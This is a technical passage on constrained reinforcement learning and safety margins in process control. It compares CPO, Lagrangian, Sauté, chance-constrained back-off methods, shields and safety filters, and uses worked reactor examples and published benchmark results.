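Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a *trust region* method, meaning that each update can move the policy only a short distance. CPO looks for the change within that distance that has the largest predicted gain in return while keeping predicted violations within the budget. It recalculates the multiplier at each update instead of carrying it over, so past errors don't accumulate. A CPO learner that shifted the share of fast runs by a few percentage points per update would stop at one fifth.

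Stooke and colleagues describe CPO as nearly guaranteeing the constraint at every update. The guarantee is inexact because CPO's predictions hold only near the current policy and come from a limited number of runs. Each update also needs a time-consuming search for an acceptable step. Stooke and colleagues cite an early comparison on the Safety Gym robot tasks in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, but they struggled to collect any reward with robot arms. CPO-based methods kept their reward near that of unconstrained learners but compromised safety, especially with complicated robots.

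Results like these may partly reflect where each method stops on the frontier. In the two-policy plant, an algorithm that ends at 3 violations can return 5 units more than one that ends at 0.5, even if both have learned perfectly.

The result of training depends on the starting value and step size of the multiplier λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that high values of either can lead to low reward, and that lower values can lead to violations. A user who lowers the step size until the return looks good may therefore have raised the return by allowing more violations.

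PID control replaces one tuning problem with another. Spoor and colleagues compared plain multiplier updates with PID updates without the derivative term, measuring how often violations exceeded the limit after a learner first reached it. PID updates reduced this share from 44.7% to 17.3% in the circle task and from 20.8% to 2.2% in the pushing task, with slightly higher best returns in both. In the button task, the share rose from 24.4% to 26.6% and the best return fell from 5.2 to 4.2. In the fourth task, driving to a goal, the PID learner never got down to the limit.

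These failures are weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, as they acknowledge. That setting was also slow. By the paper's formulas, an excess of 25 raises the plain multiplier by almost 0.9 in one update. At the same excess, the integral term of the PID version, with a gain of 0.0001, would need 400 updates to rise by 1. A controller that slow could miss the limit because it had too little time to adjust.

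Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training are the right target. A Lagrangian method only approaches its violation limit over time, so an owner who trains in a simulator could let it oscillate and deploy the best policy found during training. This is reasonable, provided that new runs confirm the choice, because the policy that looked best among hundreds probably benefited from some luck in the runs used to select it.

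Work from 2026 is mostly about better ways to adjust the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, another technique from control engineering, to estimate the combined effect of everything that pushes violations off target and compensate for it. In form, the plain and PID updates are both special cases of its rule. Its experiments, all in simulation, show less oscillation.

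Yu and colleagues start from the thermostat problem. A simple fix is to add λ²/(2β), where β is a setting, to the function minimised over the multiplier λ. The exact solution is then λ = β(C − d) whenever violations exceed the budget, which is smooth. But this is a purely proportional controller, which leaves a permanent error. The two-policy plant needs λ = 2, so at β = 1 violations would have to stay at 4, twice the budget, to maintain that penalty.

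Yu and colleagues therefore add a second signal, the average violation in recorded runs, with extra weight on the runs that earned the most. This can switch the penalty on while the overall average is still within the budget. The method reaches the exact optimum if β has the right value, but that value depends on the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. For other values, the method has guarantees on problems with a finite number of states and a small bonus for acting at random. As β grows, the bound on excess violations shrinks and the bound on lost return increases in proportion to β. For the two-policy plant, ignoring the bonus, β = 10 would limit the excess to 1 violation but allow a loss of 250, more than the plant earns. The bounds show the direction of the trade-off but are too loose to use for choosing β.

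In practice the method did much better than its bounds. On *HASARD*, the benchmark of vision-based tasks, it earned a higher mean reward than human players in six of eighteen settings while keeping to the mean budget. In four of those six, it also had fewer violations than the human players. The human scores are not an upper limit, so the result does not show how close the method came to the frontier.

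### What the average conceals

The mixture in the two-policy plant averages 2 violations per run, which meets its budget, but one run in five has ten violations. If each run is a day, the plant has about 73 such days a year. That may be acceptable if violations produce off-grade product, but not if the third violation in a day cracks a seal.

The same thing can happen without any deliberate randomness. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had learners balance a simulated double pendulum whose task reward conflicted with its safety limit. CPO and a Lagrangian learner met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some runs they were about as unsafe as a learner with no limit.

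An ordinary policy has no means of avoiding this, because its action depends only on the plant's state. At 99 °C it sets the same valve position whether it has used none of the day's budget or all of it. *Sauté RL* (the name stands for "safety augmented") makes the remaining budget z part of the state. It starts at z = d, and after each step

z ← (z − c)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for violations. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1, so the rule is plain subtraction. As long as z is not negative, the learner receives its normal reward. Once the budget has run out, it receives a large penalty n at every step instead. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process without a separate constraint or multiplier, so the Bellman equation applies and any standard algorithm can train on it.

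The requirement now concerns each run instead of the average. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite loss would have to stay within the budget in every run, apart from events of probability zero. In the two-policy plant, suppose the fast policy earns its extra 20 units evenly, 2 for each violation. A controller that knows z can run fast until it has used two violations and slow for the rest of the run. It earns 84 in every run, the same as the random mixture earns on average. But if the ten violations come in one stretch that cannot be interrupted, only the slow policy stays within the budget, and the return is 80. Requiring the limit to hold in every run therefore lowers the return by 0 to 4 units in this plant, depending on whether the violations can be divided up.

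Sootla and colleagues tested the effect of removing each component. Without the penalty n, the pendulum learner behaved much like one with no limit. Without z in the state, it kept violations far below the budget but performed the task considerably worse, because it had no measure of how much budget remained. Leaving out z did little harm in a simpler pendulum task. All runs there began in nearly the same position, so the state itself roughly indicated how much of the budget was left.

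Their most striking figures come from Car Goal, in which a simulated car must reach a target next to an unsafe area. The algorithms build on *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), the method that CPO extends. The three columns on the right show the total violation signal per run, first the average and then the levels that 90% and 99% of runs did not exceed. The CVaR-Lagrangian algorithm limits the average total in the worst 1% of runs.

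| Algorithm | Task performance | Mean | 90% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 2.96 ± 0.46 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 ± 0.46 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.47 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 ± 0.61 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 2.72 ± 0.64 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 ± 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The performance column must be a return, where higher is better, even though the paper labels it "task costs". The paper reports that CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have better average task results than Sauté on these robot tasks, and their numbers in the column are higher. On that reading, Sauté TRPO's return is about 5% lower than the unconstrained learner's and 3% lower than CPO's. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.45.

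PID-Lagrangian has the lowest mean of the three methods that limit only the average, but the highest 99% level in the table. Ranking the three by mean alone would make it look the safest.

The comparison puts those three methods at more of a disadvantage than it seems to. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at 20, the unconstrained learner's average violation for a similar robot. The unconstrained car averages 19.88, so CPO could meet a limit on the average with almost no change to the car's behaviour. The researchers also tuned Sauté's settings for this task but left CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at their defaults. All the figures come from training, not from separate tests of the finished policies.

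The results in Sauté's row fall slightly short of its theoretical guarantee. If 99% of runs have no violation and the mean is 0.22, the remaining 1% must average at least 22, which is above the budget. A finite penalty makes such runs rare but does not rule them out. Raising n does not fully solve this, because very large values produced more outliers in the double pendulum, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

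A task with a simulated robot arm is a fairer test, because its budget of 10 was well below the unconstrained average of 18. CPO met the budget on average, at 9.95, with a 99% level of 13.2. Its return was −60.88, against −60.85 without the limit. Sauté averaged 4.5, less than half of the budget, with a 99% level of 9.1, yet its return of −61.35 was less than 1% below the unconstrained one. The Lagrangian learners did not converge on this task, so their figures are of little use.

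Because the budget is only the starting value of z, one trained policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies for a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, except that some runs exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 prevented most of these overruns. An owner could use such a policy to estimate a whole frontier from one round of training.

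Each additional limit adds a variable to the state, which slows learning, and Sootla and colleagues tested only one limit at a time. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, because the learner has to exhaust its budget to learn what happens when it does.

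## Safety margins in process control

Control engineers were keeping plants within their limits long before reinforcement learning. They usually run a plant some distance inside the limit, so that ordinary disturbances rarely carry it across. This distance is called the *back-off*, and the method requires no budget or multiplier.

The economic optimum of a chemical plant in steady operation generally lies where several constraints meet (*A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*), so the back-off affects profit. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines an *active constraint* as one that the plant should keep at its limiting value to operate most economically under the current disturbances and prices. According to Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020), the simplest way to do this is to control the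 variable in each active constraint at its limit, possibly less a back-off.

### What a degree of margin is worth

To a first approximation,

lost profit ≈ back-off × profit per unit of the limited variable.

In the first reactor the limit is 100 °C, and each degree below it costs €10 an hour. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed around its setpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the owner wants a 99% chance at any given moment that the tank is below the limit. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the setpoint must be 2.33 × 2 ≈ 4.7 °C below the limit, at about 95.3 °C. With this back-off, the plant earns roughly €47 an hour less than it would at the limit.

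If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 1 °C, a back-off of 2.3 °C still keeps the tank within the 100 °C limit 99% of the time. When the tank does exceed the limit, it does so by half as much on average. The smaller back-off would recover 2.3 units of profit at one unit per degree, and in the reactor it recovers about €23 an hour. The owner could instead use the improvement to make the tank safer by leaving the setpoint at 95.3 °C, which would reduce the share of time above the limit from 1% to about two millionths.

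When there are disturbances, even the best controller has to operate some distance from the constraint, and the profit lost to this necessary back-off is part of the price of the constraint. Only the profit lost to any extra margin counts as loss to caution.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) summarizes the argument as "Narrow the variance, shift the target", but notes that control specialists work on the variance and aren't responsible for shifting the target. If nobody moves the setpoint from 95.3 to 97.7 °C, the reactor's temperature is steadier but profit doesn't rise. The institute also suggests calculating the value of a whole year's giveaway, the excess that the plant delivers without being paid for it, because no improvement in control can be worth more than that. By the same logic, better temperature control in the reactor is worth at most about €400,000 a year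 (€47 an hour for 8,760 hours).

Learning is only one way to reduce the variance. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* chooses the control structure (which valve controls which measurement) to minimise the loss from back-offs.

Skogestad gives an example from gas production, tested in simulation. A feed valve admits oil and gas from a well to a separator, and a compressor removes the gas. The compressor normally keeps the separator at 70 bar. Once it reaches full speed, the pressure rises, and at 71 bar a second controller starts to close the feed valve. The compressor therefore stays at full speed, where production is highest, and no operator has to hold back the feed as a precaution. The scheme uses a few PID controllers and selectors. If a plant already has such a scheme, a learned controller has less margin to reclaim.

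### When steadier control does not pay

The argument for lower variance applies only if the limit binds. With a limit of 115 °C, the reactor's setpoint would be at the profit peak of 105 °C whether the standard deviation was 2 °C or 1 °C. Steadier control would add a little profit only because the plant earns less on either side of the peak.

The argument also fails if the model or the instruments are wrong, because a smaller back-off leaves less room for the error. Suppose the thermometer reads 3 °C low. A constant error doesn't change the spread of the readings, so it would not show up in the recorded standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 °C and a back-off of 4.7 °C, the true average temperature would be 98.3 °C, and the tank would be above its 100 °C limit about 20% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 °C and a back-off of 2.3 °C, the true average would be 100.7 °C,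 and the tank would be above its limit about 75% of the time.

Steadying one variable usually means moving another. To hold the tank's temperature more tightly, the controller has to open and close the cooling valve further, but the valve's range is limited. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) account for this by designing a predictive controller that minimizes variability in the variables at their limits while keeping the others within theirs.

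### One moment or a whole run

The 99% in the reactor example applies to one limit at one moment. With g for the amount by which a variable exceeds its limit (negative when it is inside), such an *individual* chance constraint reads

P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for each limit and each time step separately.

The joint chance constraint described earlier becomes

P(g ≤ 0 for every limit at every time step) ≥ 1 − α.

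Keeping the tank within its limit for a whole day can require a much larger back-off than keeping it there at any given moment. With a 99% chance of being within the limit at any given moment, the tank still spends an average of 14 minutes a day above it. For a 99% chance of a day with no violations, the earlier calculation, which errs on the safe side, allowed a violation probability of about seven in a million for each minute. The back-off must then be 4.35 standard deviations instead of 2.33, so it grows from 4.7 to 8.7 °C, and the lost profit grows from €47 to €87 an hour. Reducing variance is also worth more under the stricter requirement, where halving the standard deviation would recover €43 an hour.

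Batch processes have fewer time steps but often several limits. Two limits at each of twelve time steps make 24 conditions. If each condition held independently with 99% probability, only 79% of batches would meet all of them.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, use joint chance constraints because they consider limits that hold only in expectation inadequate for safety-critical engineering. They write that, very loosely speaking, such limits fail half the time. This is right if a method only keeps the average temperature at a limit of 100 °C, since about half of all temperatures are then above it. It does not apply to a limit on the expected number of minutes in violation, which the owner can set as low as necessary.

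### Tuning the margin and the policy together

In the reactor, the back-off followed directly from a known standard deviation. With a learned policy, the standard deviation also depends on the back-off, because changing the back-off changes the policy that training produces, and that policy determines how much the temperature varies.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues solve this by repeated training. They begin with a back-off of zero and train a neural network to maximise, in the simplest version,

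J − κ Σ max(0, g + b),

where b is the back-off, κ is a fixed penalty weight, and the sum runs over all limits and time steps. Because of b, the penalty starts before the variable reaches its actual limit.

The method then simulates the trained policy many times. For each limit at each time step, it measures the distance between the average value of g and the value that only a small share of runs exceed. These distances are the initial back-offs, which are wider when the process varies more. The method then adjusts one multiplier for each limit, which scales all of that limit's back-offs. For each set of multipliers it tries, it retrains the policy, starting from the previous one, and counts how many new simulated runs respect every limit throughout. *Bayesian optimisation*, a search technique that fits a statistical model to the results so far, picks the next set to try. In the examples,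 the search needed at most 13 rounds.

The method uses the share of simulated runs without a violation to compute a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true probability exceeds with, for example, 99% confidence. It then steers this bound, rather than the observed share, towards the required probability. At that confidence level, with 1,000 runs and a required probability of 99%, at most two runs may contain a violation. The limited number of simulations therefore adds a small extra margin.

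Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, keep the limits separate from the reward. One network estimates the usual Q(s, a). For each limit j, another network G_j(s, a) estimates the worst value of g from now until the end of the run, which Pan and colleagues call an *oracle*. In the reactor, an action might be harmless for the next minute and still cause a temperature peak half an hour later. A network that looked only one step ahead would allow it. At each step the controller searches for the action that gives

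max Q(s, a) subject to G_j(s, a) + b_j ≤ 0 for every limit j.

Once the networks have learned the process, a root-finding routine adjusts the back-offs until the required share of simulated runs has no violations. The controller must solve a small optimisation problem at every control step. In one example, this took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for nonlinear MPC.

Both approaches need a simulator that can produce many runs. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray and colleagues address the possibility that this simulator is wrong. They fit Gaussian processes to data from past batches. These models give a standard deviation with each prediction, which is larger where there are few data. Mowbray and colleagues use the standard deviation to set the back-off. They also add it to the reward as a penalty, so that the policy avoids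 conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain.

To compute the back-off, they first divide the permitted probability of violation equally among the limits. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one limit fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. They then apply the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. If ι is the permitted probability for one limit and σ the standard deviation, a sufficient back-off is

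b = σ √((1 − ι)/ι).

The back-off is much larger when it does not assume a normal distribution. For the reactor's 99% probability, the formula gives 9.95 standard deviations, or about 20 °C, compared with 4.7 °C under a normal distribution. Mowbray and colleagues require a joint probability of 99.9% over three limits, so ι is one in 3,000 and the back-off is almost 55 standard deviations, while a normal distribution would need 3.4. They acknowledge that the inequality leads to overly cautious policies, and they multiply each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by Bayesian optimisation. Any factor below 1 loses the inequality's guarantee, so the evidence for safety then comes from simulated runs, as in the other two methods.

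### What the margins cost

All the tests used simulated batch processes. Petsagkourakis and colleagues simulated a cyanobacterium that makes the food colouring phycocyanin. The policy chose the light and nitrate feed in each of twelve intervals, subject to one limit on nitrate and another on the ratio of product to biomass. In a second version, they treated the process equations as unknown and learned a model from eight simulated batches.

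Pan and colleagues used the same bioreactor and a chemical reactor. In the chemical reactor, the policy set the feed and the jacket temperature over a four-hour batch, and had to keep the reactor's temperature below 420 K and its volume below 800 litres. Mowbray and colleagues used a microalgal culture that produces lutein, another pigment. They built their model from 32 simulated batches and tested the policy on the original equations, with several parameters varying at random.

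In the table, a run counts as a violation if it breaks any limit at any time. The objective is the final product concentration for phycocyanin and the amount of product for the chemical reactor. For lutein, it also includes small deductions for leftover nitrate and changes in the controls.

| Study and process | Required | Violations without back-off | Violations with back-off | Objective without → with | Loss |
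|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, phycocyanin, known equations | 99% | 49% | 0% | 0.167 → 0.163 | 2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, phycocyanin, learned model | 95% | 76% | 3% | 0.171 → 0.153 | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues, phycocyanin | 99% | 82% | 1% | 0.169 → 0.166 | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues, chemical reactor | 90% | 44% | 9% | 680 → 532 | 22% |
| Mowbray and colleagues, lutein | 99.9% | 93–95% | 0% | 16.6–16.7 → 15.2 | 8–9% |

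The baseline in the lutein row is a schedule computed in advance by dynamic optimisation, which assumed fixed parameters and did not react to measurements, whereas the baseline in the other rows is a learned policy without back-offs.

The losses range from 2% to 22%, and stricter requirements do not consistently produce larger losses. The chemical reactor has the loosest requirement in the table and loses the most, probably because of the slope in the margin rule. If the reaction makes much more product near 420 K, each degree of back-off greatly reduces output. In the bioreactor, a policy can stay a little further from its limits and still make nearly as much phycocyanin.

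The 22% is also only part of the reward lost by running that reactor safely. Pan and colleagues give safety as the reason for the 420 K limit, yet about one batch in eleven exceeds it. A plant could accept that only if 420 K were a normal operating limit backed by a protection system. Keeping 99% of batches within the limit would require a wider back-off and probably a greater loss.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues lost over four times as large a share of the product with the learned model as with known equations, even though the requirement was looser. Eight batches leave much of the process uncertain, and the back-off has to cover that uncertainty as well as the disturbances. The two versions also had different disturbances, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the model. More data would reduce whatever part of the loss is due to the model, without any change to the limits.

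On the phycocyanin process with a 99% requirement, Pan and colleagues' policy produced nearly 2% more than Petsagkourakis and colleagues' policy. It also violated the limits as often as the requirement allowed, while the other policy broke no limit in 1,000 runs. Demanding statistical confidence may therefore explain part of the difference in yield. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also applied a small penalty for changing the light and feed, which may have reduced their yield a little.

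Each of these losses combines the reward lost to the constraint itself with the reward lost to caution. A policy without back-offs breaks the limits in roughly half of all runs or more, so its return is not an estimate of the best return possible within them. That best return lies between the two figures in each row, if the trained policy meets its requirement.

The compliance rates are less certain than the table suggests. Pan and colleagues report a violation rate of 1% from 400 runs, or about four runs with violations, which could easily happen even if the true rate were 2%. Mowbray and colleagues saw no violations in 500 runs, but a policy that violates its limits in one run per 1,000 would have a 61% chance of producing the same result. At 95% confidence, their result supports a compliance rate of at least about 99.4%. Confirming 99.9% at the same confidence would take roughly 3,000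 runs without a violation.

Two of the studies also compared their policies with nonlinear MPC, which used the nominal model and no back-off. Pan and colleagues found that MPC's phycocyanin output was 0.168, slightly more than their policy's, but it broke a limit in 53% of runs. In the chemical reactor, it made 714 units and broke a limit in 66% of runs. These rates are about what one should expect from a controller that aims directly at the limit. On the lutein process, MPC averaged 11.6, against 15.2 for the learned policy, largely because its solver often found no action that satisfied the limits. Mowbray and colleagues say that these benchmarks do not represent the state of the art, which includes versions of MPC with margins for uncertainty.

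The lutein results give some support to the argument about variance. The learned policy's objective had a standard deviation of about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the precomputed schedule. However, any controller that reacts to measurements has this advantage over a fixed schedule. To show that learning itself reduces the margin, a study would have to compare the policy's back-off with that of an MPC controller tuned to the same probability of violation.

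Mowbray and colleagues also warn that their policy is likely to do worse if a batch starts in conditions not covered in training. An MPC controller can update its model with new measurements during the batch, but they did not try to update the learned policy online. The mismatch in their test was mild, with an objective of 15.29 on the learned model and 15.23 on the original equations. The test is therefore little evidence of how the policy would perform on a plant with a badly calibrated sensor or a reaction missing from the model.

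## Shields and safety filters, and whether they cost reward

Shields and safety filters check each action just before it reaches the plant and change it only if it could take the tank out of the region from which a controller can still bring it back. The tank can therefore run up to the edge of that region, whereas a back-off keeps the operating point away from the limit all the time, including the many hours when there is no risk of crossing it.

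### Computing a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute a shield from a finite model of the plant and a formal safety specification. Engineers often write the specification in *linear temporal logic*, a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the tank, it could be "always (temperature below 100 °C)". A specification can also include a deadline, such as "if the cooling pump stops, the feed closes within two minutes". This translates into a small automaton that counts the minutes since the pump stopped, and the count becomes part of the model's state. In both cases, the result is a model in which some states are labelled "unsafe".

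For an absolute guarantee, the model lists what can happen without assigning probabilities, and the calculation assumes that the disturbances always produce the worst of those possibilities.

In a third invented reactor, the reaction speeds up so much as it gets hotter that cooling cannot always remove the heat fast enough. Each minute the controller chooses full or half cooling, and the feed arrives at either its normal temperature or warmer. The table gives the change in reactor temperature over the next minute, first for a normal feed, then for a warm one.

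| Temperature now | Full cooling | Half cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 96 °C or below | −2 or −1 | +1 or +2 |
| 97 °C | −1 or 0 | +1 or +2 |
| 98 °C | 0 or +1 | +2 or +3 |
| 99 °C | +1 or +2 | +3 or +4 |

The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, here all temperatures of 100 °C or more. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, some feed can lead to an unsafe state. The first pass marks 99 °C, where the tank can gain a degree even under full cooling. The second adds 98 °C, because a warm feed can raise the tank to 99 °C despite full cooling. The third adds nothing, since full cooling at 97 °C holds the tank at 97 °C in the worst case, and the algorithm stops. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

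The resulting shield permits an action if every possible feed leaves the tank at 97 °C or below. It allows only full cooling at 96 and 97 °C, and either setting at 95 °C or below. Half cooling at 96 °C could not break the limit within the next minute, but the shield blocks it because it can lead to 98 °C, from which two minutes of warm feed would carry the tank past 100 °C. The shield is permissive because it blocks no action that a policy guaranteed to stay below the limit could have used.

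The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the price of the product, but it can still be too large. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states. Four process variables with 100 levels each give 100 million combinations, but six give a trillion. The shield also needs the current state. If the laboratory measures the concentration twice a day, the shield can permit only actions that are safe for every concentration the tank might have, so the plant loses some reward because it lacks a sensor.

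### Blocking before the choice or replacing after it

In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learner can still look for the one that yields the most reward. Some algorithms, including PPO, have "masked" versions that accept such a list.

In *post-shielding*, the learner chooses any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, but someone has to choose the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the safe action closest to the original, or the learner's second choice if the algorithm ranks its options.

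Replacing actions can also mislead the learner. Suppose the learner proposes half cooling at 96 °C, the shield substitutes full cooling, and the tank drops to 94 °C. If the learner records this as the result of half cooling, it overestimates how much half cooling lowers the temperature. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward to the action the plant received.

Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment. The record then pairs each proposed action, such as half cooling at 96 °C, with whatever happens after the learner proposes it, and stays consistent as long as the filter never changes. The resulting policy may keep proposing half cooling at 96 °C, because training never included the results of actually applying it. The policy should therefore run only with its filter.

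### Filters for continuous plants

When a valve can take any position between 0 and 100%, a safety filter can't rely on a finite list of actions to block, so it usually looks for a safe action near the proposed one.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, attach a *safety layer* to the policy. A neural network estimates from past data how sensitive each limited variable is to the action, which gives a linear prediction one step ahead:

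next value ≈ c(s) + w(s)·a.

Here c(s) is the present value and w(s) the sensitivity. If the policy proposes the action μ and the limit is C, the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + w(s)·a ≤ C.

When at most one limit is active at a time, the answer needs only a few arithmetic operations:

a* = μ − λw, with λ = max(0, (w·μ + c − C)/(w·w)).

Suppose a is the valve opening relative to the position that holds the temperature steady, and each extra percentage point lowers the next temperature by 0.1 °C, so w = −0.1. The tank is at 99.2 °C, C is 99.8 °C, and the policy proposes closing the valve by 12 points, which gives a predicted temperature of 100.4 °C. The formula gives λ = 60 and a* = −6, so the layer closes the valve by 6 points instead of 12, and the prediction falls to 99.8 °C.

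Dalal and colleagues' method requires no equations for the plant, only records of single steps. They name data-centre cooling as a use, but they tested the method on simulated objects that had to stay within a bounded region. They report no violations while the policy learned. That count excludes the 1,000 earlier episodes of random actions per task that they used to fit the linear model, which could end in a violation.

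The layer's weakness is that it checks only one step ahead. In the third reactor, even a one-step check that allowed for a warm feed would permit half cooling at 96 °C, because the next temperature cannot exceed 98 °C. Dalal and colleagues handle such inertia by leaving some slack in C. Setting C to 97 °C would work here, but finding that value requires the backward calculation that the layer was meant to avoid.

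A *control barrier function* builds the braking into the constraint. It is a function h of the plant's state x that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. For a plant with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, the filter takes the proposed action u₀ and solves the quadratic program

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −k h(x).

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. With h = 100 − T and k = 0.5 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C a minute at 98 °C, 0.5 °C a minute at 99 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. A smaller k makes the tank approach its limit more slowly, which loses reward when the best temperature changes often.

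The guarantee holds only if every point of the safe set has an action that satisfies the constraint. In the third reactor the temperature rises by at least 1 °C a minute at 99 °C, even with full cooling, so the program has no solution there. The function 100 − T is therefore not a valid barrier for that plant. The designer has to find a valid one, and an easy choice may enclose a much smaller set than the one a controller could keep the plant in.

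A *predictive safety filter* works like MPC with a different objective. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a region that a known backup controller can hold. If it finds one, it sends the first action to the plant. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence that worked. A version that needs less computation simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller. If the horizon is five minutes and recovery takes eight, either version rejects actions that would have been safe.

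*Reachability* methods compute the largest possible safe set in advance. With m(s) as the distance from the limit, negative beyond it, they solve

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(s′) }.

V(s) is the minimum distance that the best controller can guarantee from state s onward, and s is safe if V(s) is not negative. Computing V is the continuous counterpart of the shield's backward pass. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Neural networks can approximate V in larger problems, but the approximation alone does not guarantee safety.

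| Mechanism | What the designer must supply | Common source of excess caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Finite model of everything relevant to safety, formal specification | Coarse grid, exaggerated disturbances |
| Safety layer | Records of single steps, slack to cover inertia | More slack than the plant needs |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion, a valid function h | Small safe set, slow approach to the limit |
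| Predictive filter | A model fast enough to run online, a backup controller and the region it can hold | Short horizon, weak backup |
| Reachability | Equations or a simulator, bounds on disturbances | Wide bounds, approximation error |

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, object that external filters require knowledge of the plant and override the learner's choices. They instead use a network that multiplies each component of the action by a factor between 0 and 1, depending on predicted violations. They report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated robots. The network learns to predict violations during training, so it offers no safety guarantee at the start of training.

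Shrinking an action helps only if smaller actions are safer. Dawood and colleagues argue that this holds for many robots, where large torques cause wear and overheating. But if the action is the flow of cooling water, shrinking it heats the tank. An engineer could redefine the action as how far the valve is closed, but would first need to know which direction is safe.

### When a filter leaves the optimum unchanged

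As mentioned earlier, Oh and colleagues show that a filter need not lower the best safe return. They derive this from a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, which adds a set of failure states to an ordinary Markov decision process. The task is to maximise expected discounted return under a hard constraint never to enter those states.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. In the third reactor, Ω contains all temperatures up to 97 °C. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in Ω. A *perfect filter* φ turns a proposed action a in state s into φ(s, a) according to two rules:

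- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The *filtered process* is the plant together with this filter. Its states are those in Ω, the learner may propose any action, and the reward and next state result from applying φ(s, a).

The theorem assumes that Ω is not empty and that every run starts inside it. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the plant's behaviour, the reward and the filter do not change over time. The sets and functions must meet some further technical conditions.

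The plant is safe during training because the filter always keeps it inside Ω. The filtered process is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here, given the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes.

For optimality, compare the Bellman equations of the two problems. In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

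and in the safety-critical process,

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

The filter φ outputs only safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so its possible outputs in state s are exactly the safe actions. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. With a discount factor below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe return, as long as it keeps running through the same filter.

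In the second reactor, whose filter kept the tank 3 °C from the limit, a perfect filter would raise the best filtered return from 91 to 94 units an hour. The theorem eliminates those 3 units of loss to caution, but not the 6 units lost to the constraint itself. Oh and colleagues write that they resolve the misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance, but it is a misconception only if performance means return relative to the best safe policy.

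The comparison also depends on how strict the limit is. With 60 minutes of violation allowed each day, the second reactor could reach a reward of 97. A perfect filter for the strict limit would still hold it to 94, so an owner with the looser requirement would lose 3 units of reward by installing it.

Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first of its kind. In the same year, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) proved a closely related result in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their result applies to plants with finitely many states and to shields that allow a stated probability of failure, including zero. Oh and colleagues' theorem also covers continuous states and actions.

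Some of the filter's assumptions are hard to meet in a process plant. If disturbances followed a normal distribution, as in the back-off calculations, a large enough one could always push the tank past its limit, and Ω would be empty. The engineer therefore has to assume a bound on disturbances, and a bound wider than the real one makes the safe set too small. Heat exchangers also foul and catalysts age, so a filter that starts out correct may be wrong within months. However, the filter does not depend on the reward, so the owner can retrain the policy when product prices change without recomputing the filter.

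### The driving experiments

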